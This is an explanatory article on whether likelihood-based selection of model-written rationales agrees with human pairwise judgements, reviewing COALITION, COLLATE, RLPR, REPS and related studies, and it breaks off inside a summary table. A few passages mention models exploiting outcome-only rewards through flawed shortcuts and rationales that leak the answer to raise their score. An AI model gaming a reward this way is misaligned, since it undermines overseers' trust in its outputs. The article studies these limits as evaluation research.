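# Using human pairwise judgements to check whether likelihood-based selection picks the better model-generated rationale

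## What is likelihood-based selection, and why check it against people?

Likelihood-based selection is an automatic way to choose between several explanations that a language model has written for the same question. It requires questions with recorded correct answers. A program gives a model the question with each explanation in turn, measures the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer, and keeps the explanation that makes this probability highest. Researchers use the method to produce training data and training signals without paying people to grade explanations. The method doesn't test whether people would choose the same explanations. The direct way to find out is to show a person two of them side by side and ask which is better.

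### Rationales, reference answers and tokens

Researchers call these explanations rationales. A rationale sets out the steps that lead to an answer, or explains how to approach the question. *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes two rationales that a small model wrote for a question about how many hours a week a man spends looking after ten dogs, if each dog needs half an hour of care a day. Both rationales get to 5 hours a day and multiply by 7, but one ends at 25 and the other at 35. The reference answer, which is the answer the dataset records as correct, is 35.

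Interest in rationales grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model for its intermediate steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this improved the results of large models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, and that a 2022 method called STaR later trained a model on its own successful rationales. STaR only checks whether a rationale reached the correct answer, so it cannot rank two rationales that both succeed or both fail. It also needs a program that can recognise a correct answer however the model words it, which is easy for "35" and hard for a paragraph. A likelihood gives a graded number in all of these cases.

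The number comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To score a reference answer, the program supplies the answer token by token and reads off the probability the model gave to each. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that scoring needs only one pass of the model over the answer, so it takes less computation than having the model write an answer and then marking it.

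### Choosing between two rationales

COALITION, a training method that Patnaik and colleagues developed for models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, uses the simplest form of this procedure. Two variants of one model, each fine-tuned on a different half of the same instruction data, generate one rationale each. A third variant, fine-tuned on all of the data, scores them. It receives the question, one rationale and an instruction to analyse the rationale and give the correct answer, followed by the reference answer. The program combines the probabilities that this model assigns to the reference answer's tokens into one score, repeats the process for the other rationale, and selects the one with the higher score. Some other methods use the same model to generate and score the rationales.

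If the reference answer consists of the tokens a₁ to a_T, the score is

log p(answer | question, rationale) = log p(a₁ | question, rationale) + log p(a₂ | question, rationale, a₁) + … + log p(a_T | question, rationale, a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.06, and its natural logarithm is −2.81. Scores are never above zero, and the one nearer to zero wins.

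The procedure can also be used with more than two candidates. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several rationales with the reference answer in view, discards those in the wrong format and keeps the one with the highest log-probability. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the same sum. It keeps everything the model wrote before its final-answer box, replaces the answer in the box with the reference answer, and adds up the log-probabilities under the model being trained.

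### Variants that can change the winner

Not all methods combine the token probabilities this way. Some use the product itself, others divide the log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, and others subtract the score the answer gets without a rationale, which measures the gain from adding one. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product.

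Several of these changes don't affect which rationale in a pair is selected. Both rationales answer the same question, so the program scores them on the same reference answer. Taking a logarithm preserves the order of the scores. Dividing by the answer's length divides both scores by the same number, and subtracting the no-rationale score takes the same amount from each. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the negative log-probability per token, so the rationale with the higher log-probability always has the lower perplexity.

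The average is different. Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 with no rationale; 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9 after rationale A; and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 after rationale B.

| Way of combining the token probabilities | Rationale A | Rationale B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product (sequence probability) | 0.041 | 0.060 | B |
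| Log-probability | −3.21 | −2.81 | B |
| Log-probability per token | −1.07 | −0.94 | B |
| Gain in log-probability over no rationale | 0.48 | 0.88 | B |
| Average probability | 0.62 | 0.40 | A |
| Gain in average probability over no rationale | 0.25 | 0.03 | A |

Yu and colleagues prefer the average because one small factor can greatly change a product. In their example, token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) give products that differ fivefold, although the first token may be improbable only because a synonym was more likely. The averages, 0.54 and 0.55, hardly differ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, see this insensitivity as a fault. Easy tokens can dominate an average, they argue, so a trivial or even empty rationale can score well while the hard token stays improbable. They prefer measures under which one near-zero token probability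 sharply lowers the whole score. Which side is right about A and B depends on the first token. If it is the number in "35 hours weekly", A has failed at the only part that matters and B should win, but if it is just a phrase with likelier alternatives, A's low probability there is noise.

Wang and colleagues also try weighted sums, which give more weight to tokens that the model gave low probability without a rationale. Two of their weightings rank the pair above differently. Dividing each token's probability with the rationale by its probability without one gives A 4.1 and B 4.8. Multiplying it instead by the negative logarithm of the probability without a rationale gives A 1.36 and B 1.31.

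The length of the rationale can enter as well. In their survey of such scores, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a method called NOVER that divides the log-probability per token by one plus the logarithm of the rationale's length before turning it into a perplexity. If A runs to 200 tokens and B to 50, the adjusted perplexities come to about 1.19 and 1.21. Lower is better, so A now wins, purely for being longer. (NOVER has a separate bonus for brevity, which applies only when the shorter rationale also has the better perplexity.)

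Subtracting the no-rationale score can produce a tie if the program also cuts off negative results, though it cannot reverse the winner. Yu and colleagues clip the gain to the range from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues set negative gains to zero. If the three tokens had averaged 0.65 with no rationale, A and B would both have scored lower than that, so both gains would have become zero and the pair would have tied. Rounding can also produce ties when the raw product is used for long answers. Three hundred tokens at 0.7 each have a joint probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which a computer working in single precision stores as zero, but it can easily store the logarithm, which is about −107.

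When an answer is one token long, the product and the average are equal, so the choice between them doesn't matter. COALITION's five datasets are close to that case, with reference answers such as "5", "B" and "A. eggplant". The variants can differ more as answers get longer.

A human check of one variant therefore also covers any variant that picks the same winners. Sequence probability, log-probability, perplexity and unclipped gain all pick the same rationale for a given question, so people agree with each of them to the same extent. Average probability can pick a different one, so it needs its own comparison. The equivalence holds only within a question. When a researcher pools scores across questions, for instance to keep every rationale above some threshold, answer length and the no-rationale score can also affect which rationales are selected.

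### What the winners are for

COALITION uses its winners and losers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other, compared with a frozen earlier copy of the model. As *DiARC* (2026) notes, DPO needs no explicit reward model, meaning a second model trained to grade outputs. The preferences in DPO originally came from people. COALITION uses the likelihood score instead, which is the most obvious reason to ask whether people would have made the same choices.

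Standard DPO uses the order of a pair but ignores the margin, so it treats a pair with scores of 0.41 and 0.40 the same as one with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Side-by-side human judgements are well suited to checking these pairs because they also record only the order.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Piao and Park, like Yu and colleagues, use the likelihood score itself as the reward. The size of the score then matters, not just which output scores higher. Two versions of the score that always rank outputs the same way can therefore still lead to different trained models, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues found when they compared probability with log-probability. Pairwise agreement with people is thus weaker support for this use than for DPO.

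A third use is filtering. Patnaik and colleagues keep a pair for training only if the winning rationale makes the reference answer more probable than it was with no rationale. This filter seems to remove most pairs. GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset that includes the problem about dogs, has about 7,500 training questions, or 3,750 for each of the two writers. In the first round, each writer trained on 1,317 pairs of newly written rationales. The proportion on the other four datasets is similar, between 35 and 38 per cent. If the filter accounts for the whole loss, then in nearly two cases out of three even the better rationale did not help the scoring model. Part of that may be due to the prompts, which are worded differently with and without a rationale. The "winner" is only the better of two rationales, and both may be poor.

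### Why the score is a proxy

The score measures how well a text prepares one particular model to produce one particular string. That is close to the goal if a rationale exists only to help a small model reach correct answers, in which case a person's opinion of its prose doesn't matter. Patnaik and colleagues present their score primarily as a measure of usefulness for the task, but they also propose that people read the rationales as explanations of the model's answers. Those readers may want an explanation to be correct at every step, complete, or clear, and the formula measures none of these qualities.

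A rationale can score well without being good. For example, it can reason badly and still reach the right answer. Zhong and colleagues warn that rewards based only on the outcome let models find shortcuts through flawed logic, and they add rewards for individual steps as a remedy. Yet they measure those steps against a model rationale picked by the log-probability of the answer, so the remedy relies on the kind of score it is meant to correct. A rationale can also raise the score by stating or paraphrasing the answer without supporting it, which is known as answer leakage. Subtracting the no-rationale score corrects for answers that were already probable, but it does not remove this problem because, as Yang and colleagues observe, it does not identify a causal effect of the reasoning.

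Likelihood-based selection can also reject good rationales. One reference answer may cover only part of what a sensible person would accept, so a rationale that leads to an equally good answer in other words gets a low score. When the scoring model was already nearly certain of the answer, two rationales might score 0.998 and 0.997. The method still picks the first, although such a small difference is almost no evidence about the quality of either.

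In a human check, a judge reads two rationales for the same question and either names the better one or says that neither is better. This is a pairwise judgement. A pair is decided if the judge names one and tied otherwise. The agreement rate is the share of decided pairs in which the judge and the likelihood score choose the same rationale, and choosing at random would give about 50 per cent. Patnaik and colleagues ran a check of this kind with two paid annotators. Yu and colleagues also compared their score with human labels, but their annotators marked single responses as correct or incorrect. A score can be good at separating right from wrong and still do no better than chance at picking the better of two correct rationales.

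## What did the direct human test find?

Two paid annotators compared pairs of rationales for 75 questions. When they preferred one rationale, the likelihood score had picked the same one about 81 per cent of the time. Patnaik and colleagues report this in an appendix to their paper on COALITION. The appendix also gives other percentages, one of them higher, but they have little to do with the score.

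### Questions, rationales and judges

The researchers randomly drew 15 test-set questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. In WinoGrande, the task is to choose which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence; in PIQA, which of two methods would achieve a practical goal; and in HellaSwag, the most plausible continuation of a passage. CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has five-option questions that require everyday knowledge.

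Each of COALITION's two model variants generated one rationale per question. They were prompted for reasoning "useful to another AI assistant" in reaching the correct answer, so the rationales weren't intended for human readers.

COALITION has two further steps, and the annotators judged their output too. A trained system has no reference answer for a new question, so it can't compute the likelihood score. Instead, a small classifier called the controller chooses between the variants. The researchers trained it to predict, from the question, which variant's rationale would get the higher likelihood score. The controller then picks a variant to refine the chosen rationale by rewriting it, and the refined version is the final output. For each question, the annotators therefore had the two original candidates and a refined version of one of them.

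They answered four questions about these texts:

1. Is the final rationale useful, meaning that it is correct and correctly explains how to get the answer? The only labels were "totally wrong" and "totally correct".
2. Did refinement improve the rationale it started from?
3. Is either of the two original candidates better than the other?
4. If so, which one?

Only the last two questions test the likelihood score. The annotators saw the rationales in shuffled order so that position would not consistently favour one source.

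Question 3 can be hard to answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Patnaik and colleagues print two rationales for a problem about Sylvie, who earns $600 a month and, after five years with her company, gets a yearly rise of 10 per cent of her initial salary. The task is to find her annual salary three years later. One rationale adds $600 for each year and gets $2,400. The other correctly adds $60 and gets $780, but gives this monthly salary as the answer instead of multiplying it by 12 to get $9,360. Both are wrong, but many people would call the second better because it is missing only the last step. Someone who cared only about the answer could reasonably say that neither was better. The instructions define "useful" for question 1 but don't define "better" for question 3.

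### The counts behind the percentages

On average, the annotators said one candidate was better in 62.67 per cent of cases. In 80.85 per cent of those, they chose the candidate with the higher likelihood score. The researchers published only percentages, so the counts that follow are reconstructions.

Going by the percentages, each annotator seems to have decided about 47 of the 75 pairs (62.67 per cent) and agreed with the score on about 38 of those 47 (80.85 per cent). Picking at random would have produced about 23 or 24 matches. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 38 out of 47 is about 67 to 90 per cent, so the result is clearly better than chance but not precise.

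Because the percentages are averages over two annotators, they give only the totals, which are 94 decided pairs out of 150 judgements and 76 matches. The annotators could have reached these totals in slightly different ways, for instance with 37 matches for one and 39 for the other. An even split of the decided pairs fits best. If one annotator had decided 46 pairs and the other 48, no whole numbers of matches would average to 80.85 per cent.

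| Outcome for one annotator (reconstructed) | Pairs | Share of all 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator prefers the rationale that the score selected | 38 | 51% |
| Annotator prefers the other rationale | 9 | 12% |
| Annotator says neither is better | 28 | 37% |

The agreement rate rightly excludes the 28 ties, since a judge with no preference can't agree or disagree with a choice. But the likelihood method picks a winner in those pairs too. If similar pairs reach the training stage, the model learns to favour one rationale over another that people consider just as good. COALITION filters out pairs whose winner doesn't help the scoring model, which might remove some of these, but the researchers don't report applying the filter to the 75 test pairs.

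The two annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.7331 on whether either rationale was better and 0.5105 on which one was better. Their disagreement on which was better limits how closely any score could match both of them.

The first kappa gives a rough estimate of how many pairs both annotators decided. If each annotator decided 47 of the 75 pairs, kappa would be 0.772 with eight pairs decided by only one of them, and 0.715 with ten. The published figure lies between these, so the researchers may have calculated it another way, perhaps one dataset at a time. It still suggests that both annotators decided about 42 or 43 pairs. The second kappa presumably comes from those pairs, because choices can be compared only where both annotators made one.

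### Why the 87 per cent figure is about something else

The highest percentage in the human study is 87.33%, the share of final rationales that the annotators labelled totally correct. This is 131 out of 150 judgements and can't be a whole number out of 75, which confirms that the published figures are averages over the two annotators. Patnaik and colleagues conclude from the 87.33% that the final rationales are reliable and align with human preferences.

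The human test does not show that likelihood-based selection picks the better rationale, because the annotators judged each final rationale by itself, without comparing it with an alternative. The controller, not the likelihood score, chose the rationale, and it did so without access to the reference answer. A variant then rewrote the chosen rationale, which could have made it better or worse. Even without those two steps, the quality of the selected rationales would depend heavily on the quality of the candidates. If both candidates were correct for 87 per cent of questions and both were wrong for the rest, choosing at random would also produce correct rationales 87 per cent of the time.

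The likelihood score shaped the training of both the variants and the controller, so the 87.33 per cent is some evidence about whether the whole method works, but it doesn't show how much selection contributed.

In a second study, *Learning Together to Perform Better*, the same team (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) ran almost the same test on COLLATE, a related method with no refinement step. They again used 15 questions from each of the five datasets, this time with three paid annotators. The share of final rationales that were totally correct was lower, at 72.0 per cent against 87.33 per cent for COALITION, but agreement with the likelihood score was slightly higher, at 84.0 per cent. The annotators found one rationale better in 78.67 per cent of cases, or about 59 pairs each.

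The COLLATE result makes it less likely that the 80.85 per cent agreement was a fluke, but it isn't an independent replication because the team, datasets and scoring method were the same. The gap of about three points between the two agreement rates is far too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

### The repeat with GPT-4o as judge

For COALITION, the researchers also asked GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, the four questions about every item in the five test sets. The sets contain about 17,000 items in total, more than half of them from HellaSwag.

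| Percentage of cases | Annotators | GPT-4o, combined | GSM8K | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | CSQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One candidate is better | 62.67 | 71.21 | 80.18 | 72.24 | 74.27 | 61.21 | 68.13 |
| Judge and likelihood score agree (decided pairs only) | 80.85 | 88.01 | 92.71 | 85.11 | 88.29 | 89.41 | 85.20 |
| Refinement improved the rationale | 36.00 | 59.66 | 69.19 | 61.29 | 57.33 | 53.47 | 57.01 |
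| Final rationale is totally correct | 87.33 | 82.55 | 77.69 | 77.83 | 85.29 | 83.40 | 88.53 |

GPT-4o's choice matched the likelihood score's in 88.01 per cent of decided pairs overall, and in 85.11 to 92.71 per cent on individual datasets. (The other combined figures are simple averages of the five datasets, which here would give 88.14, a negligible difference.) Agreement was highest on GSM8K, where GPT-4o also most often judged one candidate better than the other. This makes sense for arithmetic, where often only one of the two rationales reaches the right number.

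The repeat with GPT-4o has more than 11,000 decided pairs, so its sampling error is very small. It also shows that the agreement isn't confined to one or two datasets, which the human study couldn't establish because each annotator decided only about nine pairs per dataset. But the larger sample only makes the estimate of GPT-4o's judgements more precise, without making them a better substitute for human judgements.

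The same results give a reason to doubt that GPT-4o is a good substitute for human annotators. GPT-4o found that refinement had improved the rationale in 59.66 per cent of cases, while the annotators found an improvement in only 36 per cent. The small human sample is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 26 to 47 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is above that range on every dataset. The mix of questions can't explain it either, because both figures weight the five datasets equally.

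GPT-4o was not simply more generous than the annotators, since it labelled fewer of the final rationales totally correct. One possible explanation is refinement-aware bias. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of evaluation by language models, defines this as a tendency to judge a response differently depending on whether it is original or refined, so that a refined answer can get a better verdict even if its content has hardly improved. Question 2 identifies one of the rationales as refined, so this bias could have affected GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o may also have given credit for small improvements that the annotators ignored, or for extra detail, which the refinement prompt asks for.

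Patnaik and colleagues also measured how often Llama3-8B answered correctly when it received a rationale along with the question. On GSM8K it scored 77.26 per cent with unrefined rationales from the first variant and 81.06 per cent with rationales from the full system. GPT-4o judged that refinement had improved 69.19 per cent of the GSM8K rationales. The two results are compatible because a rationale can become clearer without leading to a different answer. However, most of the improvements that GPT-4o reported can't have turned a wrong answer into a right one unless refinement also turned nearly as many right answers into wrong ones.

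The mismatch is larger on HellaSwag. GPT-4o labelled 83.40 per cent of the final rationales totally correct, but Llama3-8B answered only 63.23 per cent of the questions correctly with COALITION's rationales. The researchers don't name the model that generated the rationales GPT-4o judged, but none of the six models they tested with COALITION got above 69.91 per cent on HellaSwag, so there is a large gap whichever model it was. Either these models often had a correct rationale and still chose the wrong ending, or GPT-4o accepted many rationales for the wrong one. The second possibility is more worrying for the test of selection, since a judge who accepts a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may also prefer it to a sound argument for the right one.

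The 88.01 per cent figure could still be right. It is inside the confidence interval for the human result, so GPT-4o and the annotators may well agree on which candidate is better while disagreeing about refinement. The researchers could have checked this by comparing GPT-4o's choices with the annotators' on the same 75 questions, but report no such comparison.

### What the researchers don't report

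The most important missing detail is whether the judges, human or GPT-4o, saw the reference answer. Patnaik and colleagues say only that the annotators received the question and the rationales. A judge who knows the answer can often settle a pair by checking which rationale reaches it. The likelihood score depends on the same answer, so some of the agreement between the judges and the score would then come from their shared use of it. Without the answer, judges have to rely more on how convincing each rationale is.

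A model-written rationale can mislead people even on commonsense questions. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers on a five-point scale, with and without a rationale written by GPT-4o. On CSQA questions, a rationale for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.45 points. A rationale for the right answer lowered its rating by 0.44, possibly because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. People still rated the right answers higher, but the gap shrank from 1.94 points to 1.05. These results suggest that two fluent rationales would make the choice harder for someone without the reference answer. Because people rated single answers, the results don't show how often someone would choose the wrong rationale in a side-by-side comparison.

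The refined rationale may also have influenced the annotators. It could have shown them the right answer even if nobody gave it to them. It could also have drawn attention to the candidate it came from, which appeared in both question 2 and question 3, while the other candidate appeared only in question 3. The controller, which was trained to predict the likelihood winner, had chosen the candidate that appeared twice. If the annotators tended to favour that candidate because they had seen it before, they would have agreed with the likelihood score more often for a reason unrelated to quality. Separate sessions for the different questions would have prevented this, but the researchers don't describe how they organised the work.

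They also don't give the annotators' expertise or training, or say whether the two worked independently. They averaged the two annotators' results and don't mention discussing or resolving disagreements, so it is unclear how often the score matched a choice both annotators made. In describing the human study, they don't name the small model that wrote the rationales or break down the results by dataset. They also write in the ethics statement that they did not annotate any data manually, which is confusing, but they probably mean training data.

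Finally, they give no counts and no confidence interval for the agreement rate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports both for a similar comparison. Its annotators compared pairs of answers, and the researchers checked the annotators' preferences against scores from a language model. The annotators called 39 of 96 pairs equally good and agreed with the scores on 41 of the other 57, or 71.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 82 per cent).

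## What have other human checks of rationale scores and selectors found?

Other research teams have also compared automatic scores and selectors with human judgement, with mostly favourable results. None of them repeated the COALITION test. Their annotators did other tasks, such as marking responses right or wrong or reading fiction that a model had written from a plan, so each result provides only partial evidence on whether likelihood picks the better rationale.

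### Telling right responses from wrong ones

RLPR, a method from Yu and colleagues, rewards a model with the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. The researchers tested whether correct responses get higher scores than incorrect ones. They drew questions from DeepScale, a mathematics collection, and WebInstruct, which covers general subjects. A publicly released model wrote eight responses to each question, and annotators marked every response correct or incorrect. The researchers then randomly selected 50 questions per collection from those with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

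Yu and colleagues measured ranking quality with AUC, the chance that a method scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect). A rule-based verifier, which uses fixed rules to compare each answer with the reference, reached 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions. A language model trained to mark answers reached 0.92 and 0.69. The paper shows the probability score's AUC only in a chart, but it reports that the score beats the trained model by at least 2 per cent on mathematics and 20 per cent on general questions. If those are percentage points, the score's AUC is at least 0.94 on mathematics and 0.89 on general questions. If they are relative gains, the minimum for general questions falls to 0.83. The probability score is clearly the best of the three on general questions, but the rule-based verifier may be just as good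 on mathematics.

The rule scores low on general questions because it rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and report that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 per cent in general science. For a checker that only outputs "right" or "wrong", AUC is the average of the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. If the rule in RLPR never accepted a wrong answer, an AUC of 0.95 would mean that it accepted 90 per cent of the correct ones, and 0.61 would mean 22 per cent.

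The probability score largely avoids this problem because the program replaces the response's own answer with the reference answer. It also rarely produces ties, whereas a right-or-wrong checker produces one whenever it accepts both responses or rejects both.

These labels concern answers, not reasoning. AUC narrows the test further because it only compares right responses with wrong ones, while a selector must also choose between two right responses or two wrong ones. Each question's eight responses yield 7 to 16 comparisons, depending on how many are right, for a total of 350 to 800 per collection. These comparisons are far from independent because they come from only 50 questions.

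Within those limits, the RLPR results help with some choices that the COALITION test leaves open. In both collections, the average token probability separated right from wrong responses better than the sequence likelihood did, which is human evidence for using an average instead of the product that COALITION uses. The scoring model can also be very small, since even Qwen2.5-0.5B did better than the trained verifier on both kinds of question. Larger scoring models helped on general questions but added little on mathematics.

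Yu and colleagues also checked whether the score simply reflects response length. The rank correlation between score and length within a question averaged −0.060, and its p-value was below 0.05 for only 8 per cent of questions. The 8 per cent figure is weak evidence, because with eight responses a correlation must be stronger than about 0.74 in either direction to pass that threshold. The average near zero is more reassuring, though positive correlations on some questions could be cancelling out negative ones on others.

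### When the right answer has a bad rationale

Labels that cover only the answer can miss unsound reasoning behind right answers. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, answer questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. It answered 59 per cent of them correctly, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19 per cent of the rationales behind those correct answers to be valid. One invalid rationale was for a question about whether Supreme Court justices serve longer terms than most senators. It gives a justice's term as nine months, treats that as longer than a senator's six years, and reaches the correct answer, yes.

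GPT-4's verdicts agreed reasonably but far from perfectly with the researchers' on 100 rationales (Cohen's kappa of 0.62). The prompt told GPT-4 to reject a rationale when in doubt, so the valid share of 19 per cent could be too low. It is probably not too low by much, because the researchers found only three rationales without errors when they read 100 rejected ones from StrategyQA. If that rate held for all the rejected rationales with right answers, the valid share would rise to about 21 per cent. The format of the questions matters more, since a model that guesses on a yes/no question is right half the time. The figure is also specific to an old, small model, and current models would presumably do much better.

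Gupta and Joshi note that what counts as an error depends on what a reward is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. By that standard, any method that checked only the answer would produce false positives for four out of five right answers in this experiment. Kawabata and Sugawara did not test a likelihood score, so we don't know how often it would make the same mistake.

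### REPS and its human comparison

The proposed remedy, REPS, has the model compare its own rationales. It starts with eight solutions to a question, all with the right answer, and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. For each match, Llama-2 7B is given the question, the correct answer and both rationales, and picks the more factual and logical one. It repeats the comparison five times, alternating the order of the rationales, and the one picked most often advances. The winner of the tournament becomes a positive example for training a verifier, a second model that scores complete solutions. Ordinary verifier training uses any solution with the right answer as a positive example.

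The researchers then compared the two verifiers. Each verifier picked one of five new solutions to a question, and when the picks differed, a judge chose the better rationale. The researchers judged 100 random pairs per dataset themselves, in random order. They preferred the REPS verifier's pick in 63 per cent of pairs on ARC-Challenge (science questions), 60 per cent on DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) and 61 per cent on StrategyQA. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were similar, from 56 to 60 per cent.

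Across the three datasets, REPS's pick beat the trained verifier's in 184 of 300 comparisons, or 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 67 per cent. The advantage looks real but modest. This win rate isn't comparable with COALITION's 81 per cent agreement rate, because it depends on the selector REPS was compared with. REPS would probably have won more often against random choice.

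Right answers explain little of the REPS verifier's advantage in this comparison. The five candidates could include wrong answers, so REPS could have won by picking more right ones. But on StrategyQA the two verifiers chose right answers almost equally often, 67.25 per cent of the time for REPS and 67.10 for the ordinary verifier. Any wins REPS gained from having the right answer must have been nearly cancelled by losses of the same kind, so most of its advantage has to come from the rationales themselves. On ARC-Challenge the gap in right answers was larger but still small, at 54.75 against 52.40 per cent.

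A harder test using GPT-4's labels supports the same conclusion. The verifiers had to find the one valid rationale among five candidates, two of which had right answers but invalid rationales. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | Ordinary verifier | REPS verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.90% | 53.05% |
| DROP | 36.02% | 40.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% |

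REPS gained least on DROP. The researchers suggest that flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer on this task, so the answer is a good guide to the rationale. If they are right, a score based on the answer should also be safest on such tasks.

There are two reasons for caution about the human comparison. First, the judges had designed REPS, and random order doesn't fully hide which verifier chose which rationale. Length could have revealed this, because the researchers found that larger tournaments with more comparisons per match picked longer rationales. Those tournaments also produced verifiers that were worse at finding valid rationales. Second, a judge can reasonably prefer one rationale when both are bad, as in a published example that asks whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The rationale that REPS selected gives the bird's weight as 0.4 grams and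 the pea's as 0.2, then concludes that they would balance. The other gives the weight of a bee instead of the bird's.

### Judging the story instead of the plan

The closest human check of a likelihood score outside question answering comes from fiction. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to reason about a novel so far and write a detailed plan for its next chapter. A second model, which they did not train, then wrote the chapter from the plan. The reward was the percentage by which the plan lowered the second model's perplexity on the novelist's own chapter. Of two plans for the same chapter, the one with the higher reward is also the one that gives the novelist's chapter the higher log-probability.

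The researchers compared model-written chapters produced without a plan, with a plan from the untrained model, and with a plan from the trained model. Annotators with jobs in creative writing read a summary of the story and two of these chapters, then said which they preferred overall and on five qualities such as plot and creativity. They did not judge the plans themselves. A comparison took about half an hour on average. The researchers used 20 chapters from four novels and collected one judgement per pair.

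Across the 60 judgements, the perplexity improvement had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.33 with human preference (p = 0.01). If the judgements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.54, but the same 20 chapters appear in all three comparisons, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Gurung and Lapata coded a preference for the chapter without a plan as 0, no preference as 1 and a preference for the chapter with a plan as 2, but they don't explain how they coded comparisons in which both chapters had plans.

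This correlation also pools different chapters, so it shows that larger improvements tended to go with more favourable judgements, but not how often people preferred the chapter written from the better-scoring of two plans for the same chapter. The comparison between trained and untrained plans is closer to a test of that, because training raised the average improvement in every genre, for instance from 0.68 to 1.68 per cent in science fiction. The published percentages imply that annotators preferred the chapter from the trained plan in 11 of 17 decided pairs, with three ties. If annotators had no preference overall, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Against chapters written without a plan, chapters from trained plans were preferred in 13 of 17 pairs, which is only just significant at the 5 per cent level.

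The annotators often disagreed. On a separate set of 20 pairs, each judged by three people, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) was 0.21 for overall preference and between 0.06 and 0.22 for the individual qualities. Gurung and Lapata chose chapters that they expected to be hard to tell apart, so agreement may be higher on other chapters. Still, when judgements vary this much, a correlation of 0.33 may be closer to the highest achievable value than it looks.

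The extra step between plan and chapter makes it harder to tell from the result whether likelihood picks better reasoning. A good plan can lead to a dull chapter if the second model writes badly, and a capable model can write a good chapter from a poor plan. This source of error doesn't matter to someone who only wants better chapters, but a direct comparison of plans would avoid it.

### Model judges and human preferences

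*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also uses likelihood to train models for creative writing. It ranks several outputs for one prompt by how probable each makes a reference response. The score depends on the finished text as well as the reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the rationale. The paper reports a mean Kendall correlation of 54.01 and a mean Spearman correlation of 57.70 with the rankings of stronger models, presumably on a scale where 100 is perfect. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.54 would mean agreement on about 77 per cent of pairs.

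That is close to COALITION's human figure, but the judges in this analysis were models. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless present perplexity as an effective proxy for human preferences. Their evidence doesn't establish that, and it relies on model judges even though they argue for their method on the grounds that such judges are biased towards certain styles and positions. Adding more model judges might not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading model judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth only about two independent votes.

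*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares perplexity with the average rating that people gave each response. Its queries have no single correct answer, so the comparison measures how well perplexity tracks the quality of a response, not whether one rationale that leads to a known answer is better than another.

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) reports that correctness, plausibility and completeness are among the best predictors of which rationale people prefer. Of these, a likelihood score is tied most closely to correctness, so it should agree with people most often when only one rationale is correct, and less often when both are correct but one explains more. GPT-4o's high agreement with the score on GSM8K is consistent with this prediction, but none of these studies tested it by separating the two kinds of pair.

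### The designs side by side

| Study | Score or selector | Items | Judges | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patnaik and colleagues, COALITION | Likelihood of the answer | 75 questions | 2 paid annotators | Two rationales | 80.85% agreement on decided pairs |
| Patnaik and colleagues, COLLATE | Likelihood of the answer | 75 questions | 3 paid annotators | Two rationales | 84.0% agreement on decided pairs |
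| Yu and colleagues | Average token probability of the answer | 100 questions, 8 responses each | Human annotators | Whether each response was correct | AUC at least 0.94 (mathematics) and 0.83 (general) |
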